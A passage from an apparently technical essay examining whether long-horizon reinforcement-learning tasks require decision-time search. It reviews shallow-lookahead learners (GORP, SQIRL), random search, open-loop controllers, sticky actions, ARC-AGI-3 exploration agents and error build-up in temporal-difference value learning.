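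The most important limitation for studying internal search is that the BRIDGE environments are deterministic. An agent could solve any of the 155 tasks by replaying a fixed list of at most 200 actions, even the 200-step Breakout task, where k is 105. A large k in BRIDGE is therefore not evidence that an agent searches at decision time.

A small k also doesn't show what a trained network computes. PPO may succeed on the same tasks as a one-step improvement on random play without representing the random policy's values. A network that stores a good action for each situation and one that searches several steps ahead could get the same scores on all 155 tasks.

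## Shallow-lookahead learners compared with deep reinforcement learning

Running a learner that can look only a few steps ahead is a more direct test of how much lookahead a task needs. Laidlaw and colleagues first compared GORP, the algorithm used to define the effective horizon, with PPO and DQN on deterministic tasks. They later built a successor, SQIRL, for tasks with randomness. SQIRL solved nearly as many of those tasks as DQN and about 70% as many as PPO.

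### GORP on deterministic tasks

GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the BRIDGE tasks. Its step counts had a rank correlation of 0.79 with PPO's and 0.65 with DQN's, compared with 0.77 between PPO and DQN. GORP's step count typically differed from PPO's by a factor of 7 and from DQN's by a factor of 11.

According to workshop slides by Laidlaw and colleagues, GORP solved 73% of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 61% and DQN 75%, but both were limited to five million steps, while GORP ran for much longer on at least some tasks, such as the 30-step version of Pong discussed earlier.

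Because the BRIDGE tasks are short, Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the three algorithms on deterministic, full-length versions of seven Atari games. The player had one life, and an episode could last up to 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes. Each algorithm trained for 50 million steps. GORP used k = 1, so it compared actions lasting a fifteenth of a second, each followed by random play. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games, better than only one of them in three, and better than neither in the other two.

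This is impressive for such a crude method, but it is little evidence about the later parts of a long game. GORP replays its whole list of chosen actions in every episode, so each decision uses more environment steps than the last. With six actions and one rollout per action, 50 million steps allow about 4,000 decisions, or four and a half minutes of play. The games were also deterministic, so GORP only needed to find a fixed list of button presses.

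### Why randomness breaks GORP

Researchers often make Atari games random by adding "sticky" actions. In the version that Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues used, the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, GORP solved only 26 of the 155 tasks.

As noted earlier, GORP's weakness is that a fixed list of actions stops fitting the state the game is in, and GORP can't reliably return to a state to average its rollouts.

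When GORP looks more than one step ahead, it evaluates fixed sequences of actions, which can't adapt to random outcomes. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to either of two rooms, and a different button gives a reward of 1 in each. An agent that sees the room before choosing a button always gets 1, but one that chooses the button in advance gets only 0.5 on average. If a safe alternative gives 0.7, GORP with k = 2 will choose it, however many rollouts it runs.

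### How SQIRL works

SQIRL stands for "shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning". It replaces GORP's averages with regression, which means fitting a function, here a neural network, to predict a number from examples. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Begin at time step i = 1.
2. Run m episodes. Follow the policies already learned for the steps before i, and act at random from step i onwards.
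3. From each episode, take the state and action at step i + k − 1 and the total reward from there to the end. Fit a function that predicts this reward from the state and action. It estimates the random policy's Q-function.
4. If k is greater than 1, go back one step and fit another function. Its target is the immediate reward plus the highest value that the previous function gives to any action in the next state. Repeat until there is a function for step i, which takes k − 1 rounds.
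5. At step i, always take the action with the highest fitted value. Freeze this policy and never change it again.
6. Go on to step i + 1, and stop after step T.

Step 3 lets the learner combine information from similar states, so it no longer needs to visit the same state twice. Step 4, fitted Q-iteration, is an approximate form of value iteration. In the two-room example, it finds the best button for each room separately and correctly values the first action at 1.

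Freezing the policies makes SQIRL much easier to analyse, because all m episodes for a given time step come from the same fixed policy. When PPO or DQN changes its policy, by contrast, it visits different states, which changes the data it learns from and therefore its next policy.

Like GORP, SQIRL does all its lookahead during training. Afterwards, the agent only has to evaluate the stored function for the current time step.

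### The stochastic effective horizon

The original effective horizon, H, depends on how many rollouts GORP needs, so it can't describe tasks that GORP can't handle. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues instead define a version that depends only on the task. They scale the rewards so that the total for an episode lies between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest gap between the best and next-best values of $Q^k$ in any state at any time step. For a k-QVI-solvable task,

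$$\bar H_k = k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2},$$

and the stochastic effective horizon $\bar H$ is the lowest value of $\bar H_k$ for any k.

In deterministic tasks, $\bar H$ is an upper bound on H, apart from a small logarithmic term, but it can be quite loose. In the four-step corridor from earlier, the best return is 2, so scaling reduces the gap at k = 1 from 1/4 to 1/8. This makes $\bar H_1$ equal to 1 + log₂ 64 = 7. The lowest $\bar H_k$ is 5, at k = 3, whereas H is 2.

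To come within ε of the best possible return with high probability, SQIRL needs at most about

$$\frac{k\,T^3\,\alpha^{2(k-1)}\,A^{\bar H_k}\,D}{\varepsilon}$$

steps of experience, ignoring logarithmic factors. As in GORP's bound, an effective horizon replaces T in the exponent.

D and α describe the regression method. D measures how much data the method needs to fit a Q-function. The proof assumes that the average squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, with D setting the size of the error. α limits how much errors grow in fitted Q-iteration. If the next-step values are wrong by some amount, the newly fitted values can be wrong by at most α times that amount, plus an error that shrinks with more data.

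Both assumptions concern accuracy only on the kinds of states that appear in the training data. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues consider the assumptions mild because neural networks are usually accurate on such states. The network must also be able to represent the Q-functions.

For tasks with few states, deliberate exploration has a better guarantee, with no exponential term. SQIRL's bound has the advantage of also covering neural networks, but for them it is far too large to predict real training times. For a network with a million weights in five layers, D is on the order of 10⁸. In a 50-step task, $T^3 D$ alone is then about 10¹³, while the experiments used only five million steps.

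### Results with sticky actions

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues added sticky actions to all 155 BRIDGE tasks. In more than half, acting greedily on the random policy's values achieves a return at least 95% of the way from the worst possible to the best. Many more tasks reach that level with k between 2 and 5. This standard is looser than the exact optimality used for the deterministic tasks, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

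They then trained each algorithm for five million steps and counted a task as solved if the average return over 100 test episodes reached the exact optimum. PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26.

| Solved by | Tasks | Also solved by SQIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Both PPO and DQN | 67 | 57 (85%) |
| PPO only | 29 | 10 (34%) |
| DQN only | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

SQIRL also resembles each deep learner at least as closely as the deep learners resemble each other. In the next table, "same outcome" means that both algorithms solved a task or both failed. The last two columns compare step counts on the tasks that both solved, and the ratio is the first algorithm's count divided by the second's.

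| Pair | Same outcome | Rank correlation | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQIRL and PPO | 124 of 155 | 0.83 | 1.38 |
| SQIRL and DQN | 128 of 155 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| PPO and DQN | 117 of 155 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

However, DQN may be a weak baseline here. It solved 117 of the deterministic tasks but only 76 of the sticky ones, while PPO's total barely changed. Some of DQN's settings also differed between the two studies. In one Procgen maze, PPO, SQIRL and even GORP found an optimal policy within 10,000 steps, but DQN failed to find one in five million. SQIRL's near-tie with DQN is therefore less impressive than its similarity to PPO.

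Unlike the deterministic tasks, most of the sticky versions require the agent to react to what happens. Each task still uses the same level every time, so a stored table of good actions would be enough.

### How much the tuning helped

SQIRL was tuned more extensively than PPO and DQN. For every task, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues tried each k from 1 to 5 and searched for the smallest m that worked, while they tried only two settings each for PPO and DQN. SQIRL's step counts leave out the experience used in this search, so the comparison overstates its relative speed. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues say that SQIRL needs much more tuning than PPO or DQN and that they see it mainly as a tool for understanding them.

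The tuning matters much less if we only want to know whether shallow lookahead can solve a task, because one successful combination of k and m proves that it can. So for the 69 tasks that SQIRL solved, at most five steps of lookahead during training were enough. (Since the test scores are noisy, a few of these policies may be slightly short of optimal.)

### The tasks only the deep learners solved

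PPO or DQN solved 36 tasks that SQIRL did not. Eight of these are Atari tasks that last more than 30 steps, including Breakout at 40 to 200 steps and Freeway at 40 to 70. SQIRL solved none of the 18 Atari tasks longer than 30 steps.

This could mean that longer tasks need deeper lookahead, but SQIRL also has less data per decision in a longer task. It learns T policies one after another, and each needs m episodes of T steps. A budget of five million steps therefore allows 50,000 episodes per policy when T is 10, 2,000 when T is 50 and 125 when T is 200. The shared network and stored data from earlier time steps reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

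Some of SQIRL's failures were also narrow, such as in 50-step Freeway, where it scored 5.67 out of a possible 5.75 points. It fell well behind in other tasks. In 200-step Breakout, it scored 2.5, while PPO reached the optimum of 3.08. In 100-step Pong, which no algorithm solved, SQIRL lost by about nine points and PPO by about five.

SQIRL did better in six full-length Atari games with sticky actions, where each algorithm trained for 10 million steps. It scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three games and lower than both in two. GORP did poorly. SQIRL's k was again tuned for each game, although m was 10 in all but one. These results suggest that a shallow learner can score about as well as PPO and DQN after 10 million steps, but they don't show that it can play optimally.

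### Does similar performance mean a similar mechanism?

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues argue that because SQIRL and the deep learners tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, the theory behind SQIRL also explains well why deep reinforcement learning works. The results are consistent with this, but there are other explanations. Rare rewards and small gaps make a task hard for almost any learner, so even quite different methods should show some correlation. All three algorithms also explore largely at random, which alone could explain why SQIRL never succeeded where both PPO and DQN failed.

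SQIRL makes its first decision while its actions beyond the lookahead are still random, and never revises it. PPO and DQN keep improving their later decisions, which can change the value of the earlier ones.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) describes a runner choosing between a ridge path and a forest path. The ridge path leads to a fork where one branch always wins and the other ends in a chasm. The forest path wins three-quarters of the time whatever the runner does next. An agent that looks one step ahead and assumes random play afterwards chooses the forest, because under random play the ridge wins only half the time. The ridge is better for an agent that will choose correctly at the fork.

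Suppose the agent learns by copying what random play did in winning runs. It always chooses correctly at the fork, but takes the ridge only 40% of the time. If it then repeatedly retrains on its own winning runs, the figure rises to 47% and then 54%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that this kind of retraining never lowers the expected return and eventually leads to an optimal policy, provided the original policy sometimes tries every action. Repeated improvement can therefore make up for shallow lookahead.

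They nevertheless interpret Laidlaw and colleagues' findings as a sign that deep reinforcement learning approximates the first round of this process, in which the agent judges each action as if its later choices will stay random. Their evidence is weak. In 140 small, randomly generated tasks, they measured how far the first-round policy departs from one that takes its own later choices into account. This measure correlated at 0.40 with how often the random policy's values pick the wrong action, and at 0.24 with an estimate of the effective horizon. They didn't train PPO or DQN on these tasks, so the experiment compares properties of the tasks and can't show what deep learners do. There don't seem to be any independent replications of the GORP or SQIRL experiments.

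## Random search and open-loop controllers as baselines

GORP and SQIRL limit how far a learner looks ahead during training. Another way to find out what a task requires is to limit the trained policy. A linear policy computes each action as a weighted sum of the current sensor readings, so it has no memory and can't compare possible futures. An open-loop policy plays a fixed sequence or rhythm of actions without using observations. If such a policy gets a high score, an agent can reach that score without memory or lookahead when it acts, however long the episode is.

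Researchers usually find these policies by random search, which tries many sets of weights and favours those that earn more reward. This is a search over policies, but it ends before the trained agent has to act.

### Guessing the weights of a small network

The crudest form of random search guesses all the weights of a network and never adjusts them. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) used it to measure the difficulty of five classic control tasks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. For each of three small network designs, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution and tested each network in 20 episodes. The simplest design was linear, and the largest had two hidden layers of four units each.

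| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best linear network | Best network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0 | 96 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120 | −123 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76 | −76 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −812 | −635 |

In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced for 200 steps. More than 3% of the random linear networks solved it, so finding one that works takes about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses include at least one about 95% of the time. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial. In MountainCarContinuous, fewer than one in a thousand of the larger networks reached the required score. The best guesses came close to the required score in MountainCar but fell far short of it in Pendulum.

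If random search finds one good network, that proves a small network without memory is enough for the task, but 10,000 bad networks are much weaker evidence that it isn't, because good weights may just be rare.

### Improving the weights by random search

Evolution strategies also try out random weights, but they start each round from the best estimate so far. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used the following procedure:

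1. Make n copies of the current weights θ and add different random noise, σεᵢ, to each copy.
2. Run one episode with each copy and record its return, Fᵢ.
3. Move the weights towards the noise that did well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i ,$$

where α sets the size of the step. The method never estimates the value of an individual action. It uses only the total return, so it makes no difference when in the episode the rewards arrive.

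Salimans and colleagues argue that evolution strategies suit long episodes. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO randomise every action, so the variance of their gradient estimates grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. Evolution strategies randomise the weights once per episode, which removes this source of growth. In Pong, learning took about 100 weight updates whether the agent acted on every frame or only on every fourth. Longer episodes still take more computation to run.

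With 1,440 processor cores, the method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. It did better than A3C, a leading deep reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time, on 23 of 51 Atari games and worse on the other 28. It used about three times as many frames as A3C but roughly the same amount of computation. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where random exploration almost never earns points.

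Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified this further by dropping the neural network. Their policies are linear, with all the weights in a matrix M. In each round, the algorithm picks several random directions $\delta_k$ and runs two episodes for each, one with a small multiple of $\delta_k$ added to M and one with it subtracted. If the returns are $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$, the update is

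$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k .$$

The sum covers only the b directions that produced the highest returns, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of those returns. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ keeps the steps from growing too large late in training, when a small change in the weights can make the robot fall over. The algorithm also rescales the sensor readings so they vary by similar amounts.

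Mania and colleagues tested random search on six standard tasks in which simulated robots learn to walk, run, hop or swim. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a set score. The second method also trains linear policies, but follows an estimated gradient. The third, TRPO, is a predecessor of PPO that trains neural networks.

| Task | Random search | Natural gradient, linear policy | TRPO, neural network |
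|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 | not reached |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 13,920 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 11,250 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 36,840 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 39,240 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

These figures make random search look better than it is, because they use the best version and settings for each task and average over only three runs. When Mania and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. They also had to remove the bonus that some tasks give for not falling over, because the algorithm otherwise learned to stand still for a thousand steps.

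"Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning" reports that its method needs at least 15 times less computation than evolution strategies, the fastest competing method. On the humanoid task, random search took about 16 processor-hours, while evolution strategies took 240 on 1,440 cores. On 18-core machines, the figures were 12 to 17 processor-hours and 197, a factor of roughly 12 to 16. The machines differed, and linear policies take less computation to run than neural networks, so the factor of 15 is only a rough guide to the efficiency of the search itself.

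The more important result for internal search is that linear policies were good enough. The humanoid walks for a thousand timesteps, and at each one the policy multiplies the current sensor readings by the same fixed matrix. But this result only covers the scores that linear policies reached. In HalfCheetah, the best linear policy scored 6,722, while SAC, a stronger deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, reached about 11,500. The higher score might require a more complex policy, or just a better search for the linear policy's weights.

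Random search is not especially efficient at learning, either. Mania and colleagues also tried it on a small control problem whose best policy is known to be linear. A method that estimated how the system behaves and then calculated a policy from that estimate needed orders of magnitude less data than random search.

### Robots that walk to a fixed rhythm

Open-loop control removes the sensor readings as well. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint of a simulated robot an oscillator that sets its target position at time t:

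$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i .$$

The amplitude $a_i$, offset $b_i$ and phase shift $\varphi_i$ can differ between joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, and all joints share these two speeds. The target positions depend only on time and these parameters, so one can calculate them all before the episode begins. An evolution strategy tunes the parameters using only the total return of each episode.

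The open-loop controller needs only about a dozen parameters per robot, on average 7 times fewer than Mania and colleagues' linear policies, 800 times fewer than PPO's networks and 27,000 times fewer than SAC's. The controller for Swimmer, a chain of links with two joints, needs only a frequency of 0.62 cycles per second and one phase shift. The next table gives average scores after a million steps of training.

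| Task | Oscillators | Linear policy, random search | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The oscillators do about as well as PPO overall. They beat SAC in Swimmer but fall far behind SAC in the other environments. (PPO's scores for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.) Scores in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d include about one point per step for staying upright, up to 1,000 points in an episode, so the oscillators' 1,235 points in Ant are not much better than standing still. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, so their scores are better evidence that a rhythm alone can produce movement.

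Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the trained robots. Noise or a fault in a single sensor sharply reduced SAC's scores and also hurt the other learners, but it had no effect on the oscillators, which don't use the sensor. Random pushes did hurt the oscillators. When SAC trained with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor, so a good score probably didn't require it.

They also moved policies from simulation to a real four-legged robot without any of the usual techniques for making such transfers work. In simulation, SAC's policy walked at 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators at 0.55. On the real robot, SAC's policy reached only 0.04 metres per second because it produced jerky, high-frequency commands. The oscillators reached 0.36, the fastest walk anyone had recorded for this robot.

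The robots still use some feedback, through a standard low-level controller that measures each joint's position and speed and works out the torque needed to bring it to its target. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one. The part that learns ignores all observations, so it can't steer towards a goal or get up after a fall.

### The Brute and sticky actions

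For years, an Atari agent could do well without looking at the screen, because the standard research version of the games was deterministic and always started in the same state. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent called the Brute that exploits this by building a tree of every action sequence it has tried and the rewards that followed. Since nothing is random, it only has to try an action once in a given position to know the result. It replays the best sequence it has found so far, occasionally taking a random action in case that leads to something better. An earlier study reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

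Sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action and also made GORP fail, were designed to expose such agents. With a 25% chance of repetition at each step, a list of 100 actions, each different from the one before, has about a three in ten trillion chance of running exactly as planned. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions.

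| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost its lead in Asterix and Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely changed. Machado and colleagues also considered simpler remedies, such as starting each game with a random number of idle steps, but the game remains deterministic after that, so agents like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would break memorised sequences, but it could also make a careful player fall off a ledge. Sticky actions give the agent a chance to notice what is happening and change its next command.

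Freeway is an exception because the Brute failed even in the deterministic version. A fixed sequence of button presses that scores about 32 points exists, since one could record DQN's, but the Brute didn't find one. The difficulty was therefore in learning the sequence.

DQN's results with sticky actions show that it responds to what is on the screen, but they aren't evidence of lookahead. A learner that estimated values with a linear function of hand-designed image features also kept most of its score with sticky actions, and it doesn't compare possible futures when it acts.

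### Are the benchmarks to blame?

One could argue that these results show the benchmarks are weak and are poor evidence about long tasks. This argument dates back to at least 2001, when Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing solved some benchmark problems of the time. According to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), the three concluded that those benchmarks didn't test difficult skills.

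This seems right for most of the older results. Swimmer's 1,000 steps last 40 seconds, during which the robot repeats the same stroke about 25 times, so the controller has only one movement to get right. The deterministic Atari games rewarded memorisation that would be useless almost anywhere else.

But anyone who gives this reply also concedes that a task can have a thousand steps without requiring any search when the agent acts. The reply does show that we can't generalize from these benchmarks to long tasks as a whole. Writing a large program doesn't consist of repeating one stroke, so we can't learn how much lookahead it takes from results about walking robots.

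### Random changes to language models

Random search has since also worked on a practical problem, tuning large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested only 30 randomly altered copies of the model in each round, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950, since 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950.

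Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of one model with 3 billion parameters from 10% to 60.5%, while the better GRPO setting reached 32.5%.

Later comparisons make the advantage look smaller. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the method competitive with GRPO, but models trained with it lost earlier skills. Their weights drifted about 1,000 times further than under GRPO for the same number of updates. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also found similar accuracy but different changes to the weights.

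Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, tested each on a small set of training problems, and kept the best 50. They then combined those copies' answers to new problems by voting. With the same amount of training computation, this random search mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison favours random search, though, because PPO and GRPO produced only one answer per question. When voting was used for every method, the others improved, and the differences shrank as training went on.

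Some of the gain was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19 percentage points of one model's improvement came from putting the answer in the required format and 12 from solving problems it had previously got wrong. GRPO's gains came from a similar mix.

The method depends on earlier training. Its results stayed near zero on untrained networks of every size, and it didn't help a model with 0.1 billion parameters. Gan and Isola attribute this to large pretrained models having many improved versions close by, while an untrained network's good solutions are rare and hard to find. Pretraining helps here much as practice on similar tasks helped with the combination lock.

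These results are even weaker evidence about search at decision time than the walking-robot results, because a language model might search, while a linear policy can't. A model tuned by random changes still writes out a response before it reaches an answer, and in Countdown it could try several combinations of numbers along the way.

### Simple exploration on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the only reward is reaching the next level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the ARC-AGI benchmarks, lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities ARC-AGI-3 requires. That should make it harder for simple baselines than controlling a walking robot.

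In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) made considerable progress on a preview of six games with a program that learns no weights. The program divides the screen into blocks of colour, estimates which are likely to be buttons, and keeps a map of every screen it has visited and where each action led. If the current screen has a promising action it hasn't tried, it tries it. Otherwise, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one.

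The program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in runs of up to eight hours. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved 19, ten of them in the three private games used for the official ranking. Random play solved six levels in those games, one more than the best entry built on a language model, which used the now outdated GPT-4.1. A bug limited the program to 12 private levels in the official evaluation, but it still placed third.

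Unlike the linear policies and oscillators, this program searches when it acts, by working out routes through its map. But it searches only through screens it has already visited and never predicts what an untried action will do. It also needs a memory of everything it has seen. Its success shows that systematic exploration was enough for many of the preview levels, but not that those levels can be solved without memory or search. The approach depends on the game being deterministic and showing everything on screen, and it failed on levels with too many possible screens.

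In the preview, the number of actions only broke ties. The full benchmark, released in March 2026, emphasises efficiency much more by comparing how many actions people and AI systems need, which should penalise trying everything. Language models now do far better on it than they did on the preview, where the leading ones initially scored 0%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model in September 2026, in a standard set-up that lets it carry notes forward. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special adapter. These scores come from different set-ups, so they are not a strict ranking.

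Memory accounts for a good part of this progress. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when it grew too long. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. A competition entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) also relies on written notes. Its language model tests guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy. Like Rudakov and colleagues' program, it keeps a record of what it has tried, but it can also use the reason one action failed to rule out a whole group of actions.

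## The cost of learning values over long horizons

Most deep reinforcement-learning methods learn values for individual states and actions, whereas random search learns only from an episode's total return. An agent with accurate values can act well with very little lookahead, but methods usually learn these values by passing information back from the reward one step at a time, and errors build up along the way.

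### Passing values back

DQN and many other algorithms use temporal-difference (TD) learning. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Bootstrapping uses the learner's own estimate for the next state, s′, in the target for the current state, s. The learner doesn't have to wait for the episode to end, and it can combine parts of different episodes. But if the estimate for s′ is wrong, the target for s is wrong too.

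Suppose a network always settles 0.1 above its targets. Without discounting, its value is 0.1 too high one step from the end, 0.2 at two steps, and 50 at 500 steps. Random errors would partly cancel out, but taking the maximum over actions pushes them upwards. If two actions are both worth 0 and the network rates them at 0.1 and −0.1, the target uses 0.1. Discounting limits this growth, but with γ = 0.999 the total error can still reach 0.1/(1−γ) = 100.

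*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes n-step returns as a common way to reduce this bias. An n-step target sums the next n recorded rewards before using an estimate, which shortens the chain of estimates. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives the chain's length as ⌈H/n⌉ − 1 for a goal H steps away. With H = 512, the chain has 511 links for one-step updates and seven for 64-step updates. However, the target then depends on n recorded actions, some of which may have been bad.

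### A lock with every state in the data

Park and colleagues measured this build-up on the long combination lock described earlier, in which a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the true value of a correct action is minus the number of steps remaining. They trained a one-step and a 64-step version of DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, for five million updates each.

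Neither version had to explore to find the reward. The one-step learner's data included every state and both actions equally often. The 64-step learner's data started from every state equally often and continued with either 64 correct or 64 wrong actions. Ordinary value iteration with a table would compute the values exactly from the one-step data. Any remaining errors had to come from training a neural network on its own estimates.

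As the locks got longer, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. Both had similar TD errors, which measure how far a network's estimates are from its own targets. But the one-step learner's estimates were much further from the true values, and this gap grew with distance from the goal. A low TD error can therefore be misleading, because small differences between estimates and their targets can add up over many steps.

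The errors are largest where even small ones can change which action the agent takes. In a lock with 512 states, the correct action at the start is worth −511 and the wrong one −512, because a mistake there wastes only one step. If the errors on the two actions differ by more than 1, the network may rank them wrongly. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimated value will then repeat the mistake forever.

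Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates improved the one-step learner little or not at all. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still succeed, but the experiment supports their claim that one-step learning scales poorly with length.

The 64-step learner's data give it an advantage in this comparison. They contain runs of 64 correct actions, which random play would produce about once in 10¹⁹ attempts, and they also make the wrong action look worse. After 64 wrong actions in a row, the target at the start is −64 − 511 = −575, so the gap between the two actions grows from 1 to 64. This may explain part of the learner's higher success rate, but it doesn't explain why its values were more accurate.

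### A billion robot transitions

Park and colleagues then tested offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, on four simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes or solve a Lights Out puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Scripted controllers generated up to a billion transitions per task by moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking to places at random. The learners received exact positions instead of images, so they didn't have to learn to interpret visual input.

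The table gives percentage success rates with 100 million transitions. The n-step methods used n = 50 for the cubes and the maze, and n = 25 for the puzzles. In a two-level policy, one network proposes a subgoal and another chooses the actions to reach it.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL (one-step values) | 0 | 20 | 13 | 17 |
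| SAC+BC (one-step values) | 0 | 19 | 14 | 36 |
| CRL (values without TD learning) | 0 | 15 | 2 | 76 |
| SAC+BC with n-step values | 0 | 71 | 21 | 91 |
| Two-level imitation | 26 | 6 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL (two-level policy, one-step values) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 76 |
| SHARSA (two-level policy, n-step values) | 36 | 96 | 64 | 53 |

The first four methods stalled as the dataset grew. On the 20-button puzzle, for example, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. Park and colleagues tried nine other remedies, including networks with up to 591 million parameters and training for five times as long. Some helped on particular tasks, especially the maze, but none was as effective overall as shortening the horizon.

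The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of SAC+BC, which differ only in their use of n-step returns. Adding n-step returns raised success from 19% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze, but had no effect on the cube task. Two-level imitation, which learns no values, succeeded in 26% of attempts on the cube task, so accumulated value error can't be the only reason that task is hard. Park and colleagues suggest that the mapping from a distant goal to the next action is itself hard to learn, and that subgoals make it simpler.

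No method mastered all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36% to 21% with the larger dataset, and no method reached the fifth of five test goals in the 24-button puzzle.

Park and colleagues also found that the standard methods generally scaled well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which shows that the recordings and the software were sound. This result is weaker evidence about horizon length, because going from 16 buttons to 20 multiplies the number of possible button combinations by 16, making the puzzle more complex as well as longer. The lock experiment is better evidence that length alone causes problems.

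### What short segments can hide

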